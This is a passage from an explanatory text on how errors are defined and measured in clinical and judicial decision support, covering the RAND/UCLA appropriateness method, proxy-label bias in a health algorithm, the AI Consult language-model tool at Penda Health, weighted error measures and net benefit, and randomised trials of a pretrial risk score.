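In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a way to fill such gaps with expert judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes each step. Under this method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing, exclusive of cost".

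Researchers first review the evidence on the procedure. They give the most weight to randomised trials, include weaker studies where no trials exist, and write a summary so that every panel member has the same material. Fitch and colleagues expect this to take at least six months of effort if no earlier review exists.

Meanwhile, experienced clinicians help the researchers write a list of clinical scenarios, called indications. Each scenario combines the facts a doctor would consider, such as symptoms, medical history and test results. One scenario for restoring blood flow to the heart describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. No patient should fit two scenarios, and patients who fit the same one should be similar enough for one answer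 to suit them all. Past lists ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

A panel of experts, often nine, then rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the rater cannot judge. In the first round, the members rate the scenarios at home without consulting one another. In the second, they meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each member receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the whole panel's, and they discuss the scenarios on which they differ before rating everything again. If they discover that they were picturing different patients, as sometimes happens, they can split or redefine the scenario. The moderator does not press them to agree, because the purpose is to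 see whether they still disagree after clearing up any misunderstandings.

The moderator also reminds members to ignore cost and to think of an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital. In one example in the manual, a doctor would recommend a less invasive procedure over bypass surgery because the surgeons at his hospital are very bad. He may be right about his patients, but the panel's rating has to ignore how good the local surgeons are. Software that applies the rating at his hospital would count his sensible decision as a departure from it.

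The second-round ratings determine the category. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. If the members disagree, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. For a nine-member panel, disagreement under the classic rule means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

Consider two panels that rate the same scenario:

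- Panel A: 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9
- Panel B: 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8

The median, the fifth rating in order, is 7 in both panels. Nobody on panel A gave a rating from 1 to 3, so the procedure is appropriate. On panel B, three members rated it from 1 to 3 and six rated it from 7 to 9. That meets the definition of disagreement, so the procedure is uncertain.

Panel B's result also depends on which definition of disagreement the researchers use. Fitch and colleagues describe a newer one, which researchers in Madrid developed so that it would work for a panel of any size. It takes the spread of the middle ratings, from the 30th to the 70th percentile, and compares it with a limit that rises as those ratings move away from 5:

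limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between 5 and the midpoint of the spread)

For panel B, the 30th percentile is 4.6 and the 70th is 7.6, a spread of 3.0. The midpoint is 6.1, which is 1.1 away from 5, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.65 = 4.0. The spread is below the limit, so panel B no longer counts as disagreeing, and the procedure is rated appropriate on the same nine ratings. Reversals in this direction are rare. The Madrid researchers found 21 among 5,566 scenarios, along with 75 that counted as disagreement only under the newer definition. Fitch and colleagues think the newer definition gives more sensible answers when most ratings are at one end of the scale. But a third of panel B expected the procedure to do more harm than good, and a patient might well want to know that. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* lists the classic definition as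 the most widely used.

An "uncertain" rating can mean that benefits and harms are close, that the experts do not know, or that they hold firm, opposing views. A doctor who sees only the category on a screen cannot tell which. When panelists disagree, some imaging criteria that Penn Medicine publishes mark the disagreement and give the scan a score of 5 instead of the panel's median.

A procedure can be appropriate without being required. If researchers also want to find patients who missed out on treatment, the panel rates the appropriate scenarios a third time, for necessity. A procedure is necessary only if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. By this standard, a doctor errs by performing an inappropriate procedure or by failing to offer a necessary one. A doctor who decides against a procedure that is appropriate but not necessary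 has made no error, and software that reduced the ratings to "do it" and "don't" would lose that distinction.

Doctors will not search through thousands of scenarios during an appointment, so researchers have condensed them into tools. At RAND, they turned ratings of 2,332 scenarios for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, into flow charts and then reduced them to 102. One chart covers women with unexplained abnormal bleeding before menopause. If nobody has taken a sample of the womb's lining, the chart labels hysterectomy "inappropriate" because the doctor has skipped a test. The woman may still turn out to need the operation. A Dutch program for enlarged prostates asked the urologist to choose a treatment first, then displayed the panel's rating and invited the urologist to reconsider.

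Errors in the ratings remain after the ratings are condensed. A Spanish heart panel had to meet again in 1996 to consider 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios. For example, the panel might have rated a procedure as appropriate after a negative stress test but inappropriate for the same patient after a positive one. New techniques and trials also make ratings obsolete.

### Whether separate panels agree

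If expert ratings are to serve as a standard, a different set of experts should produce similar ratings. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, using three nine-member panels for hysterectomy and three for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart. They drew the members at random from experts nominated by specialist societies. When judging whether the procedure was inappropriate, the heart panels agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of scenarios, and the hysterectomy panels on 70% to 88%.

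These percentages make the method look more reliable than it is. If two panels each picked 5% of the scenarios at random and called them inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90% of the list, because neither would pick most of the scenarios. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For inappropriate use, kappa was moderate, at 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which procedures were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

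Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases rated inappropriate could be about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. This warning applies to decision support because it is used for individual patients.

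Fitch and colleagues suspect that panels agree better where the evidence is stronger, as it was for heart procedures. The raw percentages fit that explanation, but the nearly identical kappas for inappropriate use do not. The choice of members has a clearer effect, so whoever picks the panel can change the standard even when the evidence stays the same. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by those in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Single-specialty panels also rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do.

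A panel's members could agree and all be wrong, but the few tests against later evidence are encouraging. A 1984 panel rated surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck when only one randomised trial existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed its ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations performed, so most of the panel's advice remained untested. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviews the studies of the method and reaches the conclusion in its title. That conclusion applies to measuring overuse and underuse, which is less demanding than advising on one patient.

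### Learning from past decisions

With machine learning, developers can give a program many past cases instead of writing rules or convening a panel. Each case has a label that serves as the correct answer, and the program finds patterns linking the facts of a case to its label. If the label is what a doctor, judge or manager decided at the time, the program learns to predict what such a person would decide, and an error is then a departure from usual practice.

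Learning from past decisions removes some mistakes and entrenches others. Suppose the records contain 100 similar patients with kidney disease who all needed a reduced dose, and a model recommends the dose doctors chose most often. If doctors gave 70 patients the reduced dose and 30 the full dose, the model will recommend the reduced dose for everyone, which eliminates the 30 errors. If doctors gave only 30 patients the reduced dose, the model will recommend the full dose for everyone, which increases the errors from 70 to 100. This kind of learning averages out noise but preserves bias, as it did for the model that imitated bail judges.

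Developers usually test a model by setting aside some of the records and checking how often its answers match them. If the doctors in those records made the same mistake, the model scores well by repeating it, so the test doesn't reveal the problem.

Local habits also affect what a model learns from past decisions. American researchers have documented large differences between regions in how often doctors perform the same procedure. According to Fitch and colleagues, researchers in the early RAND studies expected to find a higher proportion of inappropriate operations in regions where surgeons operated more, but the proportion was generally unrelated to the volume. A model trained where surgeons operate often would learn to recommend surgery often. The records could not show whether those surgeons were operating too often or surgeons elsewhere were not operating enough.

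Hiring has the same difficulty as medicine. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that racial and gender biases affect both. If supervisors at a company underrated women, a model trained on those ratings would predict poor performance for similar women who applied later, and hiring them would count as a mistake by the model's standard.

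### Outcomes and proxies

To avoid relying on the opinions of past decision-makers, developers can label cases by what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient died or the defendant missed a court date. The outcome they care about is often hard to measure, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Obermeyer and colleagues studied how a proxy label can go wrong in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help.

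The help came through care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States. At the large hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health and costs.

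Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

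The algorithm did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but its scores were biased as a measure of illness because American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the gap, including poverty, transport, discrimination and justified distrust of the health system. A patient who could not get to a specialist had no specialist's bill, so the algorithm scored that patient as lower risk.

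To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
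| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels were defensible, and each model predicted the other two labels reasonably well. But the proportion of Black patients at the top of the list nearly doubled from the first label to the last. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label mattered so much.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

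The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the algorithm. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health care algorithms.

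The new label is still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, so it can miss people who rarely see a doctor. It also measures how ill patients are, while the programme is meant to help those who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients are the ones who would benefit most. Some very sick patients may gain little from another visit from a nurse, and finding out who would gain requires comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

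Measuring recorded outcomes more accurately does not help a system pursue an aim that nobody recorded. Fitch and colleagues warn that medical records often lack information about how well patients can function and their quality of life, and that researchers may have to ask the patients themselves. Suppose a hospital trains a model on deaths and readmissions after hip surgery. Two patients survive and stay out of hospital, but one can walk to the shops and the other is in constant pain. Both have the same label, so the model cannot learn that one result was better, however many records of this kind it is given. A surgeon who accepts a slightly higher risk of readmission to give patients a better chance of walking will look worse by the model's standard than one who does not.

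### Instructions to a language model

Since 2024, Penda has used a newer kind of decision support in Nairobi that relies on a language model, a program that reads and produces text. Penda's staff wrote instructions for it in ordinary English instead of programming a rule for each condition. Korom and colleagues, who include staff from Penda and the AI company OpenAI, studied the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. This version, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

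The instructions, or prompt, contain a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and definitions and examples of three levels of concern. Penda adapted the tool to Kenya's national guidelines, local patterns of disease and its own protocols. When a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains theirs. Korom and colleagues show a case in which a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

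In this system, an error is anything the model classifies as conflicting with the instructions, so Penda could change the standard by rewording them. Its staff added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger a red alert. In early tests, the model also gave red alerts when clinicians left out parts of the patient's history. The staff considered those alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how the clinics kept notes, so they chose a more lenient threshold.

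Loose wording can also leave the standard undecided. In the prompt that Korom and colleagues published for checking vital signs, one line lists a breathing complaint without a recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as yellow, but a later line lists the same omission as red. In one of the prompt's examples, a four-year-old boy with a cough and difficulty breathing is also red because nobody recorded his breathing rate. A language model might follow one line for one child and the other line for the next, whereas a conventional program would resolve the conflict the same way each time. Penda also designed the system so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model, which may apply the same words differently.

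Instructions can cover more conditions than decision trees, since a language model can comment on conditions for which nobody wrote a tree. Physicians who reviewed the visits found fewer errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. But knowing a guideline and applying it are separate abilities. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested both in simulated medical conversations. To measure adherence, the researchers cut each conversation off just before the simulated clinician applied a guideline's recommendation, and checked whether the model's next response was consistent with it. Every model was better at detecting guidelines than at following them, in all 24 medical specialties. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's GPT-5 and a large medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B. More capable models have appeared since then and may have narrowed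 it further. If the prompt includes a summary of the guidelines, as Penda's does, the model doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to recognise which recommendation fits the patient and act on it.

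## How is the quality of a decision measured?

Researchers who have settled on a standard still have to measure how well people and software meet it. They can examine how somebody reached a decision or what happened afterwards, and the two approaches often give different results for the same case.

### Process and outcome

A decision can be judged by its outcome or by its process, which means checking whether the person gathered the right information, weighed it sensibly and followed any rule that applied. The two verdicts differ mainly because of luck. If 100 patients have good reason to accept an operation with an 8% death rate, about eight will die, and a reviewer with outcome bias would count those deaths as errors.

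Outcomes are a better measure of decision quality over many cases, because luck tends to even out. If 8% of patients die at one hospital and 14% at another over several thousand operations, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the second hospital may take sicker patients. Researchers can make the groups comparable by assigning patients at random, though they may still wait years for the outcome that matters, such as death from a missed cancer.

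Process measures are available immediately and don't depend on luck, but they mislead when the criteria have little to do with the patient's health. If repeated software reminders got nurses to record every child's breathing rate, the clinic's score would rise even with no change in how staff treated pneumonia. If the criterion is wrong, as with an outdated dose limit, care gets worse as scores improve. Reviewers also usually judge the process from written notes, so software that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve their ratings without changing how they examine patients.

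### Counting errors

When people make the same kind of decision repeatedly, researchers can count how often they make each type of error. Suppose clinicians have to decide which patients to send for further tests. An ill patient they send is a true positive, and an ill patient they do not send is a false negative. A healthy patient they send is a false positive, or false alarm, and a healthy patient they do not send is a true negative. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients they send, and specificity is the share of healthy patients they do not send.

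Say that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a hospital compares its clinicians with and without a decision support program:

| | Unaided clinicians | Aided clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 70 | 80 |
| False negatives (missed cases) | 30 | 20 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 90 | 180 |
| True negatives | 810 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| All errors | 120 | 200 |

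The program's manufacturer could truthfully advertise that missed cases fell by a third, and a critic could truthfully reply that total errors rose by two thirds and accuracy fell from 88% to 80%. The share of patients sent for tests by clinicians who were ill also fell, from 44% without the program to 31% with it.

The total number of errors is a poor measure of decision quality. A clinician who never sent anyone for tests would make only 100 errors, fewer than either group in the table, but would miss every ill patient. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts that a defendant won't reoffend will be right more than 95% of the time.

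### How many false alarms is a missed case worth?

Counting every error equally treats a missed illness as no worse than an unnecessary test. To avoid that, we can let a missed case count for *w* false alarms and compute a weighted loss:

loss = *w* × missed cases + false alarms

The unaided clinicians' loss is 30*w* + 90 and the aided clinicians' loss is 20*w* + 180, so the two are equal when *w* = 9. If a missed case is as bad as 3 false alarms, the loss is 180 without the program and 240 with it, and the hospital should not use it. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the loss is 690 without the program and 580 with it, so the program helps.

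The hospital could also test nobody, for a loss of 100*w*, or test everybody, for a loss of 900. Including those options gives the best policy for every possible weight:

| False alarms that one missed case is worth | Policy with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1.3 | Test nobody |
| 1.3 to 9 | Unaided clinicians |
| 9 to 36 | Aided clinicians |
| More than 36 | Test everybody |

Whoever sets the weight therefore decides whether the program "reduces error", even though nobody disputes the counts in the first table. The people who set it may not be the ones harmed by the errors. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender. The lender loses money if it approves a loan that the borrower fails to repay, but if it refuses somebody who would have repaid, most of the harm falls on the applicant.

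Asking a doctor for the value of *w* outright would probably produce a blank look. It is easier to ask how likely an illness must be before the doctor would act. If a patient's chance of being ill is *p*, leaving the patient alone has an expected loss of *p* × *w*, and testing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. A doctor who is undecided between the two must think these are equal, so:

*w* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

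Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the threshold with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so gives finding a cancer nine times the weight of avoiding an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold can reasonably differ between patients. A man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a lower risk, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want to wait until the risk is higher. They treat 20% as the upper limit for this decision, because the cancer is so dangerous that it would be unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing a biopsy.

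Vickers and a colleague, Elkin, introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare tests across a range of thresholds. The method uses a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the threshold. The last term converts false alarms into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10%, the unaided clinicians' net benefit is 70/1,000 − 90/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.06, which is equivalent to finding 60 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The aided clinicians also score 0.06, because 10% is the threshold at which the two groups tie.

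| Threshold | Weight of a missed case | Unaided, per 1,000 | Aided, per 1,000 | Test everybody, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 65.3 | 70.5 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 47.5 | 35.0 | −125.0 |

A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold in a reasonable range. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test only if it has the highest net benefit across that whole range. The program in the example would pass if all reasonable thresholds lay between about 3% and 10%. It would fail if some doctors and patients had good grounds for a threshold of 20%.

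Clinicians can disagree by much more than that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means that a missed cancer is considered as bad as 19 unnecessary advanced operations, while a 40% threshold means it is considered as bad as 1.5. If clinicians disagreed that widely about the illness in the worked example, some would be right to want the program and others would be right to refuse it.

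Some popular measures weight errors in a way their users never chose. Researchers often add sensitivity and specificity together, which gives 160% for both groups of clinicians in the example. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising this sum amounts to setting the threshold at the share of patients who are ill. That share is 10% here, so a researcher who uses the sum to conclude that the groups do equally well has assumed that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms.

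Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), omits the weight. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 in a study of 894 women. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91. Doctors who followed the model would then withhold advanced surgery even from women who almost certainly had cancer. A high AUC is a reason to investigate a model further, but it isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should use it.

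Net benefit applies one weight to every missed case, although missing an aggressive cancer is worse than missing a slow-growing one. It also omits the time and trouble of using the program unless researchers subtract them separately.

### What a reference standard can see

All of these counts depend on knowing which patients are ill. In practice, researchers judge this by a reference standard, and each common kind of standard is based on different facts.

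| Reference standard | What it draws on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Panel that reviews the notes later | The written record, agreed criteria and time to think | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Clinician who saw the patient | The patient's appearance, answers and examination | Whatever this clinician also gets wrong |
| Laboratory test | The presence of one particular condition | Conditions without a test, and whether the treatment was suitable |
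| Later outcome | What happened to the patient | What would have happened after a different decision |

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model at two Nigerian clinics. Academic physicians who read the notes rated the assisted care plans more favourably, but physicians who treated the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results.

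Errors in the reference standard can make good decisions look bad. A clinician who judged the earlier 1,000 patients perfectly would identify all 100 ill patients and raise no false alarms. Suppose researchers mark those decisions against a test that most doctors would be glad to have, one that detects 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. The test labels 90 ill patients and 45 healthy ones as ill, so the study records 55 errors by the clinician. Forty-five of these are healthy patients whom the test wrongly labelled ill, and they lower the clinician's reported sensitivity to 67% (90 of 135). The other ten are ill patients whom the test missed, which the study counts as false alarms.

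Software can also appear more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the reference standard. A panel that reads only the notes will miss a symptom that nobody recorded, and so will a program that reads the same notes. The program then scores well on those patients, while a clinician who noticed the symptom and acted on it seems to have made an error. This problem especially affects comparisons between people and software, because the people often have information that neither the program nor the panel has.

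Later outcomes may be less objective than they seem, because somebody has to record them. Studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, which are proxies for crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported and that the number the police record depends partly on police resources. They trust studies of missed court dates more, which do not depend on policing in the same way.

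### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. This is the selective labels problem, which also arose in the simulation of bail decisions. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. Its records came from human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. It could not tell who was right when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because the loan was never made.

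An evaluator can assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same income and credit history only if the officers had no other information. If the officers turned people away because of something they noticed in an interview, the refused applicants were probably worse risks than approved applicants with similar files, and the assumption makes the model look better than it is.

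*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can avoid much of the difficulty of measuring a decision's quality. In its example, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail, a deposit paid before release. A false negative is a person released on a promise who is then arrested for a new crime. A false positive is a person required to post bail who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released without it. The court never finds out who the false positives are.

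The researchers don't need to know. They give the judge a computer's recommendation in a random half of cases and withhold it in the rest. Suppose each half has 1,000 people:

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise | 750 | 740 |
| Released, then arrested again | 190 | 170 |
| Released, not arrested again | 560 | 570 |

False negatives fall by 20, as the table shows. For the false positives, let *N* be the number of people in each half who would stay out of trouble if released on a promise. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because the cases were split at random. The judge required bail from *N* − 560 of these people without the recommendation and from *N* − 570 with it, so the recommendation prevented ten false positives, whatever the value of *N*. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in each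 kind of error and weight the two as they like, even though they can't know the total number of errors in either half.

Comparing the judge with the computer alone is harder, since no court let the computer decide. The researchers can see who was right when the judge released somebody for whom the computer recommended bail, but not when the judge required bail and the computer recommended release. For the second group, they calculate one result as if everyone would have committed a new crime if released and another as if no one would have. The true result must lie between them, and the range is narrow if the judge was rarely harsher than the computer. Combining both halves of the trial narrows it further.

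### A randomised trial of a pretrial risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial that some of them had run in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, whose nine factors cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. The tool rates a person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and flags people at risk of committing a violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends cash bail or release on a promise.

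The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests. In Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), a longer preprint of the paper, they give the counts behind these figures:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

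Seeing the score brought the judge's decisions somewhat closer to its recommendations, but the researchers found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The method assumes that the two groups are comparable, which random assignment guarantees. It also assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant that the score predicted flight might break that condition. Finally, it assumes that the score in one case does not influence the judge's decision in another, which is harder to guarantee when the same judge sees some scores and not others. A judge who gradually came to assess risk the way the score does would decide both groups of cases in much the same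 way, and the trial would then understate the score's effect. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests to make this less likely, and an earlier study of the trial found no sign of it.

If the court had followed the score, it would have ordered more unnecessary bail, with no clear difference in false negatives. The researchers then calculated which weights would favour the judge. Their weight is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, the reverse of the weight in the medical example. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new arrest. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The comparison was inconclusive at lower weights, and the score was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

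The paper's summary that the score is less accurate than the judge therefore depends on how one weighs the two errors. For new crimes, the trial doesn't settle the comparison for somebody who considers the errors equally bad, or who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary bail order. The result for violent crime is stronger, with a figure of 0.35. The judge still does better than the score if a release followed by a violent crime is as bad as two unnecessary bail orders, but not clearly if it is as bad as three, and many people would consider it worse than that.

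The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the judge the score would help, and found them only among people the tool had flagged for violence and rated as fairly high risks on both other scales. Showing the score only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. They also gave the same facts about each person to Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

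Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a correct decision is incomplete. It depends only on what a person would do if released on a promise. Bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would then commit a crime, even if bail would not have prevented it, as can happen when the person pays the deposit and goes free. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had earlier analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, separating people whose offences bail would prevent from people who would offend regardless. This distinction is closer to what a judge wants to know, but drawing it requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

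Dyevre and Shahvaroughi help explain how a score can predict reoffending without improving a court's decisions. They distinguish between how accurate a tool is, whether it beats a judge, and whether a judge decides better with its help. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. A review they cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, well above guessing, for six pretrial tools, including this one. But a judge may already know most of what the score reflects, or may depart from it in the wrong cases.

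Weaker studies had been more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools. It found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, because courts that adopt a tool often change other practices at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the randomised trial more weight and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

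They may be relying on it a little too much. They call the trial reasonably powered and put the rate of the main outcomes at close to 30%, but 25% of the defendants were arrested for a new crime, 18% missed a court date and only 5% were arrested for a violent crime. With so few violent crimes, the trial could easily miss a modest effect on them. Ben-Michael and colleagues are more cautious about their own data, which cover one county and about 40% of the cases in the trial. They present their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

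## Do errors fall when decision support is introduced?

The Wisconsin trial found no significant change in a judge's errors. Medicine has more and larger field trials. In several, doctors who later reviewed clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had decision support. Researchers have had much more trouble showing that patients did better. The clearest example is AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, because researchers tested it twice in 2025 and measured its effects in different ways.

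### From fixed rules to AI Consult

Older decision support relied on fixed rules. In poorer countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), these tools could help clinicians follow official protocols more closely, but their logic was rigid, they required a lot of data entry, and they fitted poorly into clinic routines. Penda's decision trees had similar limits.

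In February 2024, Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult, which commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases, gave the feedback top marks in 64 of them and found nothing unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct. Research on older systems had found that clinicians act on advice more often when it appears automatically than when they have to ask for it. Penda therefore made the January 2025 version automatic.

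### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. After an introductory month, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That amounts to one fewer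 diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool.

The officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. For officers who had the tool, AI Consult's first check raised a red alert in 45% of visits at the start and 35% by the end. For the other officers, the software ran silently so that researchers could make the same count, and the figure stayed between 45% and 50%.

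The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The kappa between two physicians rating the same visit was 0.22 to 0.29, well below that of the RAND panels. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one, so this alone does not undermine the result. A more serious concern is that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, which may have raised their ratings. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

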